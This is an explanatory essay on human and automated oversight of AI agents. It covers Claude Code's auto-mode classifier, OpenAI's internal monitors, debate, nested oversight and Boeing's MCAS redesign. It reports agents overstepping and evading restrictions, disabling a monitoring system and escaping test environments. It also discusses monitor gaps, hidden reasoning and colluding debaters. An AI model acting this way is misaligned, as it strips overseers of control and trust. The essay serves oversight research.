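Mitchell and colleagues note that even well-studied measures such as training have had inconsistent benefits. Two of the ideas for agents are new proposals: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. Rotation and unaided practice are sensible ideas borrowed from other workplaces, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of either with people who supervise agents.

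### Four conditions in one coding session

Friction does nothing for a person who lacks the power to stop the agent, and a stop button does nothing for a person who has stopped looking. Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, set out what an overseer needs. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
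- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an overseer who had no real power, or no way of knowing, was not responsible in that respect. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. The answer matters to lawmakers because the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

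An invented coding session shows how the conditions work. A developer asks an agent to speed up a slow page in an online shop. Over 40 minutes the agent edits 12 files and runs the tests, then asks for permission to run a command that will restructure the customer database.

The developer has causal power over the files because saved versions can undo every edit. The developer can prevent a change to the database by refusing the command. But if the developer has switched on automatic approval and the agent is connected to the live database, the change may be finished before anyone can stop it. The stop button would then be close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to give a person influence. Giving the agent a separate copy of the database to work on would restore the developer's power, which greater vigilance could not do.

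For epistemic access, the developer must know that the command affects live data, that the invoicing system uses one of the columns the command will delete, and that nobody has made a backup. They do not need to follow every line in the 12 files. A well-designed request would put those three facts at the top instead of showing only the command.

The developer's self-control is in doubt because they have already approved 29 requests this afternoon without incident. Sterz and colleagues say that people lose self-control when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander. On their account, the job is at fault, so telling the developer to concentrate will not fix the problem.

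Intentions are less obvious. The developer wants a safe database but also wants to finish by five, and their manager counts finished tasks. Sterz and colleagues warn of such conflicts when the same person uses a system and oversees it. They also warn that accountability can backfire. If the developer has to file a report after every refusal, approving becomes easier than refusing.

The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from how well they would have supervised. Still, if an organisation takes away its reviewers' power, they probably won't keep feeling in charge.

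### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports data from real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. In the terms used earlier, these users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

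That reading is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they use automatic approval more often. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, and rarely has to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Suppose that all users, whatever their experience, interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and 1% when it is not. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, a user who auto-approves 20% of sessions will interrupt 5% of turns overall, and one who auto-approves 40% will interrupt 9%. This would account for the whole increase even if no one had become better at supervising. But the assumed gap between 21% and 1% is very wide, so greater use of automatic approval probably explains only part of the rise.

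Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Interruptions could then rise while supervision got worse. For example, if beginners' tasks go wrong in 6% of turns, beginners who interrupt 5% of turns could catch at most five in six failures. If experienced users' tasks go wrong in 15% of turns, those who interrupt 9% could catch at most three in five.

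Users' reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either, because many interruptions are ordinary collaboration and only some are override in the sense that matters for safety. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone, or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

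The study does show that experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted more often. To show that they supervised better, Anthropic would need to know how many turns should have been interrupted and what share of those the users caught. The product has also changed. In August 2026 Anthropic made a more autonomous setting the default for most plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate is to be expected because most requests are probably safe, but it is little evidence that users examine them carefully.

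### Displays and understanding

Critics of the design view object that a better display will not enable operators to understand work that is beyond them. A warning can alert the developer that a database is live, but it can't supply the mathematics needed to judge an algorithm they could not have written. As agents take on harder work, more of their decisions will require knowledge that their operators lack.

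Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that better explanations are necessary, but that people need critical skills to use them, and heavy use of agents may erode those skills. Explanations can also be wrong, and can make people trust a system more than they should. Half of their programme therefore concerns the organisation, which should put people with the right expertise in the role, keep that expertise fresh, and make sure nobody supervises for too long without a break.

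The designers also argue that override takes less understanding than critics suppose. Sterz and colleagues require only that a person know enough to reduce the risk. The captain who flew out of Denpasar misdiagnosed the problem with his aircraft but still chose the right switch. Similarly, a supervisor who cannot follow an agent's reasoning can often see that the agent is about to delete records or pay a stranger.

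This answer works when the harm has effects that a person can recognise in time. It works less well when the harm is hidden in the product, such as a subtle flaw in security software that passes every test and fails a year later. Anthropic notes that coding is a favourable case because people can test and compare software before they release it. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. An organisation can confine its agents to work its staff can judge, but it then gives up the tasks where a more capable machine would be most useful.

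## The view that machines should check machines, with people supervising the checks

Several AI companies let agents do more work than people could check, and have other machines do most of the checking. People write the rules, and a monitor applies them by reviewing an agent's actions and blocking or reporting some of them. The monitor is an automated system, often another AI model. A person looks only at the cases it reports.

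Part of the appeal is that a monitor gives human reviewers more time for each decision. A reviewer facing 400 requests an hour has nine seconds for each. If a monitor settles 99% of them, four remain, and the reviewer has 15 minutes for each. The monitor also doesn't get bored, but the reviewer now relies on it to pick out the four requests that most need human review.

Some researchers want machines to help judge AI's work as well as monitor it. They work on scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. This is much more ambitious than using machines to clear routine requests, and the evidence that it works is weaker.

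### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, now the default on most Claude Code plans, an AI model called a classifier allows or blocks routine actions that a person would otherwise have been asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company tuned the classifier to catch agents that go further than the user wanted to finish a task, or that misjudge what an action will affect. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of code.

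Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later. It keeps narrow permissions the user has already granted but drops the broadest ones, such as permission to run any command, since they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

The classifier reviews everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier got worse at catching agents that had overstepped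 when Anthropic gave it the fuller record.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a yes-or-no output without reasoning and tends to block. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, this stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to recheck only the flagged actions, which lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. It also clears some actions that should have stayed blocked, and the full process missed 17% of a small set of real oversteps.

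The classifier compares each action with more than 20 default rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, switching off logging, running code from untrusted sources, and skipping review on shared systems. The classifier then checks whether an exception applies and whether there is evidence that the user authorised the action. It should interpret that evidence narrowly. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the deletion, because the job may belong to someone else. Users can change the rules and exceptions and list the services they trust.

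When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with no way to ask anyone, the process ends.

In the invented coding session, a developer asked an agent to speed up a slow page. Under auto mode, the agent's edits to 12 files would go through without review, but the classifier should stop the command that restructures the customer database, because the developer never mentioned the database. The agent might then find another way to speed up the page, and the developer would not have to answer a thirtieth approval request that afternoon.

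But the classifier could also get this wrong. It has not received the results of the agent's earlier actions, so it may have no sign that the database is live. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when the system lacks context about its surroundings. Anthropic still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

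### What reaches the person

Auto mode rarely prompts the user. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before 20 were blocked. Users therefore have good reason to read each request, and approval fatigue should be much less of a problem than when every command produces a prompt.

The weakness is that the user learns only about actions the classifier stops. If it misses a dangerous action, the action runs without asking the user, so even a very attentive user can't prevent it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reads every request. The company does not offer it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

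The coding-tool company Cursor lets its classifier open files before judging a command, since a command that runs a program may be safe or unsafe depending on what the program contains (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). This gives the classifier context that Anthropic's lacks, but also exposes it to whatever somebody has written in those files. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs, so it is hard to tell which misses fewer unsafe actions.

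Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Most blocks go back to the agent, and only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. Before the classifier, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40% of actions blocked. The system spares people many interruptions, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions got through, which matters more for safety.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

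OpenAI monitors its staff's AI agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers or users intended. In March 2026 it reported that its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Unlike the classifier in auto mode, this monitor received the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning. It sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

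The monitor found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task. OpenAI had not detected sabotage or scheming in real use, which is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised them. The remaining 0.1% of traffic also deserves more attention than its size suggests, because it came mainly from custom and local set-ups, where agents may be more likely to do something unusual.

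By the autumn more machinery stood between the agent and the human reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers:

- activation probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity
- a model that reviews the agent's behaviour
- an investigative agent
- an automated investigation.

The human response comes after these. The design resembles a funnel, with people at the narrow end.

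More layers should give the responders fewer false alarms and better-prepared cases, but may also make them more dependent on the machines' account of what happened. To check the agent rather than the investigator's summary, a person would have to go back to the original record. If the summary leaves out the decisive detail, 15 minutes of careful reading may do no more good than nine seconds.

Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that, in a three-week outside test for METR, an AI evaluation group, they found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood in July.

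### Debate between AI systems

Auto mode's rules mostly concern harm that people can describe in advance. Debate is meant for questions whose answers a person cannot check directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a 10,000-line program contains a security flaw but could never read it all. One debater argues that the program is safe, and the other points to line 6,212 and explains how it fails. The judge now has to assess one line and one argument. Debate works if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that a dishonest debater usually loses to an honest one.

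Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and several groups tried it with language models in 2023 and 2024. According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), those experiments showed that a judge's accuracy can improve when the judge interacts with a stronger model. But the groups tested only a few models, so their results showed little about what happens as models improve.

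Engels and colleagues ran debates with models of widely varying ability, using 20 questions from each of four collections. Two models argued over three rounds, and a third judged the transcript without access to the source text. On three of the collections, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That makes sense, because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

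The encouraging result depends on the debaters really opposing each other. Two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, for instance if they were copies of one model with the same unwanted goal. Some positions are also easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. Engels and colleagues acknowledge both problems but did not test them.

### Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor

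Another approach has a weaker supervisor train the stronger model by labelling examples as good or bad. In 2023 Burns and colleagues reported that the stronger model sometimes outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from, so it is not necessarily limited to the supervisor's level. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 pieces of code as safe or unsafe and get 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, so a stronger model trained on these labels may find it easier to learn the real difference between safe and unsafe code. It will then label code more accurately than its supervisor. But if the supervisor always passes the same kind of flaw, the model can learn that pattern too, and will then pass the flaw as reliably as the supervisor did.

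People's mistakes about difficult work are often systematic. A reviewer who doesn't know about a type of attack will miss it every time. The supervisor also can't easily tell what the model has learned, because that would require correct labels for the examples the supervisor got wrong.

### What happens as the gap grows

These methods are of little use if they stop working once the supervised system is far more capable than its supervisor. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens, using four games in which a "Guard" model tries to oversee a "Houdini" model that tries to defeat it. One game was debate. In the others, the Guard had to identify a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, find a deliberate flaw in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

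They rated the models with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two sides have equal ratings, and about a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. Each model also had a general rating, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes, so the team could see how much an increase in general ability helped on each side.

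The team then considered oversight in steps, all of which have to succeed. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted checker of a third, and so on up to the model that people want to use.

In one of their examples, the final model is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and its Houdini rating is 300 points above that Guard's rating. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the first Guard oversees the final model directly, it succeeds 15% of the time. A model halfway between them is 250 points weaker as a Houdini than the final model, so the first Guard is only 50 points behind it and succeeds 43% of the time. The halfway model then becomes the Guard for the final model. Its Guard rating is 250 points higher than the first Guard's, so it is also 50 points behind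 and succeeds 43% of the time. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%.

| Steps | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. Two steps work best here, but they barely improve on one. Adding steps helps a great deal in games that favour the Guard more, but not at all in games that favour the Houdini.

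With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates in the four games were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding flaws in code and 9.4% for the escape story. A judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, so its much higher rate is barely better than chance.

These figures are not estimates for real systems. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the tested range. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. No people acted as Guards. The study still supports a warning, because oversight in these games became less likely to succeed as the gap grew.

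Multiplying the steps' success probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues note that errors could compound. If a Guard wrongly approves a deceptive model, that model then checks the next one. Even when a single round is fairly safe, the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. If each round has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance that control has survived falls below half after seven rounds.

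### Who checks the checker

A monitor that people rely on also needs supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). A second monitor could watch the first, but it would need supervision too.

The best reply is that people can test a checker without redoing its work, if they have a set of cases whose answers they already know. Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of internal coding sessions to 6,122 labelled examples. Really dangerous actions were too rare in ordinary use, so they also created artificial ones. They ran the same case several times and took a mixture of "allow" and "block" as a sign that the rule was unclear. Whenever they changed the policy, they had to update the labels to avoid testing the checker against old rules. OpenAI lists similar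 tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic.

Testing the machine checkers is a better job for a person than approving hundreds of commands. The person has time to think, the cases vary, and the work produces a measured error rate. Boeing had no evidence this good for its assumption about pilots. But the tests cover only failures that somebody has seen or imagined. They also require people who can label the cases correctly, which gets harder as the agents' work moves beyond what those people understand.

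### Shared blind spots

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if 8% of harmful actions are of a kind neither can detect, together they miss just over 8%, so the second monitor adds little.

AI monitors are likely to share blind spots with the agents they check. A company may build both from the same model or train them on similar data. If the model has learned to treat a harmful shortcut as acceptable, the monitor may not flag it. A model with goals of its own might even decide not to report a copy of itself. OpenAI has run several monitors over the same activity, including older models, which adds some variety. But older models from the same company are still closely related, and weaker ones may not follow what a newer agent is doing.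 Human reviewers would add more variety if they miss different things than the machines do.

### When the reasoning goes unwritten

Many monitors depend on current models' habit of writing out their reasoning before they act, and that habit is weakening. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its thinking in readable text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

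This loss doesn't affect auto mode's classifier, which never receives the agent's reasoning. The classifier can still block a forbidden action regardless of the reasoning behind it. The loss matters more when each action looks harmless and only the reasoning would reveal their purpose.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Some monitors the company uses are already based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Part of the difficulty is that researchers need to know what a model was "thinking" to test whether a tool has read it correctly.

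### Weak judgement on open questions

A monitor can compare an action with a rule against deleting data. Judging whether a research plan is good is much harder, and companies that want AI to do safety research will need a person or a system to do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research plans.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

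Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move a score by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test may understate the models' ability, because it measures agreement with experts and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model's choice could differ from the experts' because it is better. But an organisation would need some evidence of that before it let the model overrule its researchers, and TASTE doesn't provide any.

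Some parts of safety research are fairly easy to measure, as Baig and colleagues point out, but for many questions there is no automatic way to judge the quality of the work. This suggests that machines can take over checks with a clear rule or a measurable result, while people keep the questions that have neither. Experts often disagree on those questions, even after discussing them.

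## The view that the machine's power should be limited so that no rescue is needed

Training, better displays and AI monitors are all meant to catch a dangerous action in time. Many safety engineers think that if people can survive a failure only by responding perfectly, the designer should change the system so that an ordinary response, or none, is enough. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current whether or not anyone is watching, and nobody has to work out why the current rose.

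Boeing eventually did this with MCAS.

### How Boeing redesigned MCAS

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA explained in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system was no longer to depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS.

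MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and the speed trim system for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the sensors and in the airflow on each side of the nose. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have switched MCAS off on all three. When the readings agree, the software uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, so a flickering sensor has little effect.

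With only two sensors, the software can't identify which one is wrong, but it doesn't need to. A crew can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, and Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with and without it. Because the software compares the sensors, the design no longer relies on pilots to readily recognise a movement they did not command, since a sensor failure like the ones on those flights no longer causes that movement.

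If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, however, it ignores that sensor and MCAS continues to operate using the other. A second failure could then activate MCAS wrongly. The FAA considers two independent failures on one flight extremely improbable, and the second change limits what MCAS could do if they happened.

That change stops repeated activation. Originally, each new input moved the stabilizer further from its current position, and MCAS made more than 20 inputs on Flight 610. Now MCAS acts once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees in total, which takes a little over nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. The thumb switches now pause MCAS without resetting it. It can act again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold, which won't happen while a sensor is stuck on a high reading. Boeing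 no longer has to assume that a pilot will return the aircraft fully to neutral trim after every input.

The third change stops MCAS from moving the stabilizer so far that pilots can't hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS if the difference reaches a set limit. Pilots can then keep the aircraft level without using the thumb switches or the cutout switches. Safety therefore no longer depends on pilots relieving the force on the column immediately or following the right procedure from memory. Boeing had also assumed that countering the failure would take no exceptional strength, and the software now ensures this. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach the limit, because the other changes should stop it first.

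Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stressed how little Boeing had to change to make MCAS harmless when wrongly triggered. Checking the changes took much longer, with the FAA alone spending more than 60,000 hours. The review also found that a fault in a flight control computer could send false commands to the stabilizer. This failure was extremely unlikely, but it still required the pilots to act in time. Boeing added a monitor across the two computers that shuts such commands down.

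Pilots of the redesigned aircraft must still handle false readings, which can set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display, and the FAA required new training and procedures for this. The runaway stabilizer checklist also remains, although the FAA expects that crews will never need it. Override is now an extra layer of protection that the aircraft no longer depends on to survive this fault.

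### Runtime assurance

Boeing could limit MCAS's power because MCAS was simple. Some controllers are useful because they are complex, and nobody can check everything they might do. Engineers can put a simpler system around such a controller, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor tracks whether the machine is inside a region shown to be safe, and if the machine is about to leave, a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over. The approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand the complex controller.

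Suppose a learned program steers a warehouse robot, and the simple controller can only brake. The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the robot needs this many metres to stop:

0.2*v* + *v*²/4

The stopping distance is 0.45 metres at 1 metre per second and 2.85 metres at 3 metres per second. The safe region therefore ends well before the wall, at the last point where braking can still prevent a collision. These distances do not allow for human reaction time.

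This works because the danger depends on distance and speed, the effect of the brakes can be predicted from physics, and a stationary robot is safe. For a general AI agent, the relevant facts include every file, account and message it can affect, and how other people will respond. A command that is harmless in one folder may be ruinous in another, and ten steps that each look safe may together cause harm.

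Stopping an agent may not be safe either. If the simple controller halts it halfway through moving customer records, each database may end up with half of them. The crew of Flight 302 had a similar problem after cutting power to the trim motor. A backup would often need to restore the previous state as well as stop the agent.

Engineers can still define a safe region for part of an agent's work. They can require that a trading agent never hold more than $10,000 of one share, or that a coding agent never write outside one folder. Stock exchanges do the same for whole markets when they halt trading automatically. But these boundaries prevent only the harms that somebody thought of in advance.

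### Permissions, undo and budgets

In practice, limiting an agent's power mostly means limiting what it has access to. In the invented coding session, an agent speeding up a shop's web page asked to restructure the customer database. A developer who held this view would never have given the agent the database password. The agent could still have edited the page, but it could not have damaged the data, even if the developer was tired and clicked "approve".

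Reversible actions give people more time to catch mistakes. The alignment director at Meta had to stop her agent before her emails were gone. If the agent had been able only to move messages to a bin it couldn't empty, she could have restored them the next day. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can keep a copy from before each change. But someone still has to notice the mistake before the copy expires, and some actions, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone.

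In an isolated environment, the agent works on a copy of the system, so its mistakes stay in the copy. But the finished work has to be moved to the real system to be useful, and any hidden flaw moves with it. The isolation can also fail, since agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI have got out of test environments.

Spending limits can fail the way the original MCAS did, when Boeing limited each input but not the total. If a company limits its purchasing agent to $200 an order and sets no total, the agent can place 300 orders overnight and spend $60,000. A daily cap of $1,000 would prevent that. But if the company runs 50 agents, each with its own cap, they can still spend $50,000 a day, so the cap has to apply to the budget they share.

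A company can also bar the agent from some actions, such as deleting backups or switching off logs, so that no reviewer can approve them. These actions then stay locked even if the reviewer is tired or the agent's explanation is convincing. If one is really needed, a different person can do it by hand, using credentials the agent never receives. Unlocking an action should have no other effect, whereas taking the Patriot launchers off standby amounted to an order to fire.

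None of these limits requires the operator to understand the agent's work, but the developer must understand what each permission allows. Permission to run any program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything the computer can do.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a more capable agent need not be more independent, because developers decide how independent it is. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sets out five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

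The essay follows one agent through several levels, with the same model, tools and research task. A user who is an operator plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant leaves the planning and research to the agent and can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to take direct control. The last two roles, approver and observer, roughly match a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

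Which tools an agent gets is a separate choice from how long it runs without supervision. An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day unsupervised and do little harm. Another agent might have dozens of tools but stop often to ask its user for advice. The essay describes the first as having high autonomy and low agency, and the second as having more agency and less autonomy.

Restricting an agent's tools is a better choice than lowering its autonomy for anyone who doubts that operators can keep up. Removing a tool reduces the possible harm even if the user understands nothing, while lowering autonomy helps only if the user can judge the extra decisions they are given.

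Sienicki and Sienicki also treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions when they analyse how an AI system acting on its own might cause a catastrophe. On this analysis, an organisation could prevent some catastrophes by restricting autonomy or access, even as capability grows. They warn that these restrictions would not prevent others, since people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

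### What the limits cost

The obvious objection is that limits make an agent much less useful. MCAS lost almost nothing in the redesign because it had one small job and still does it. But an agent is valuable largely because it can do many things without asking. If it can't spend money, for example, it can recommend a flight but not book it. Fixed rules can also block a lot of harmless work, which understandably creates pressure to loosen them.

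Some limits have much smaller drawbacks than others. Backups and isolated copies take storage and a little time, but leave the agent free to do almost anything inside the copy. How much benefit a ban removes depends on the agent's job. If an agent saves a company 100 hours a month and only five of those come from work on live customer data, banning that work removes 5% of the benefit. If the company bought the agent to manage live customer data, the same ban makes it worthless.

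Limits on an AI's actions also do little to prevent harm from bad advice. An agent with no permissions can still recommend a flawed design, and an engineer who can't judge the design may build it using their own access. As AI moves into work that its users don't understand, more of the risk will come from such advice.

### Withholding systems that nobody can bound

If no set of limits is good enough, a company can decide not to release a system or not to build it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios about models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought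 the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check what happened in the tests. They are good evidence that well-placed people are alarmed, but weaker evidence of what the models can do.

The companies' staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is surely right about override, because the company's own staff become the operators and may understand the model's work no better than customers would.

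Anthropic has held back its next model at an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company was delaying this stage by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until improvements are made to the filters meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. Those filters don't address whether an operator could stop the model itself.

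Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the engineers' rule, though it depends on someone being able to measure both capabilities and safeguards.

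The delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate is that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does. Six more weeks of security work could still make the next model safer, which was Anthropic's stated aim. But the models after it will need safeguards almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

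Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put both waits into the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. The delays were this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

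Some critics think slowing down is the wrong aim. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near a precipice, where the driver needs to stop rather than ease off a little. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

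The disagreement is about whether anyone knows how to make such systems safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Short delays at the right moments may be enough if Amodei is right, but if he is wrong, the engineers' rule points to stopping. The FAA grounded the MAX while Boeing fixed the software, rather than letting it fly a reduced schedule, although by then two crashes had shown that the fault was deadly.

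### Competitors who drop the limits

A company that limits its agents or withholds a model may lose business to one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, but one day's share price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

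Competition can also provide a safety argument against stopping. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if a careful company develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if its rivals do. If the careful company stops, it lowers the odds by 20 percentage points. But this assumes that the rivals' odds stay the same. If they were rushing to keep up, they might slow down once the careful company stopped, and their odds would improve. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

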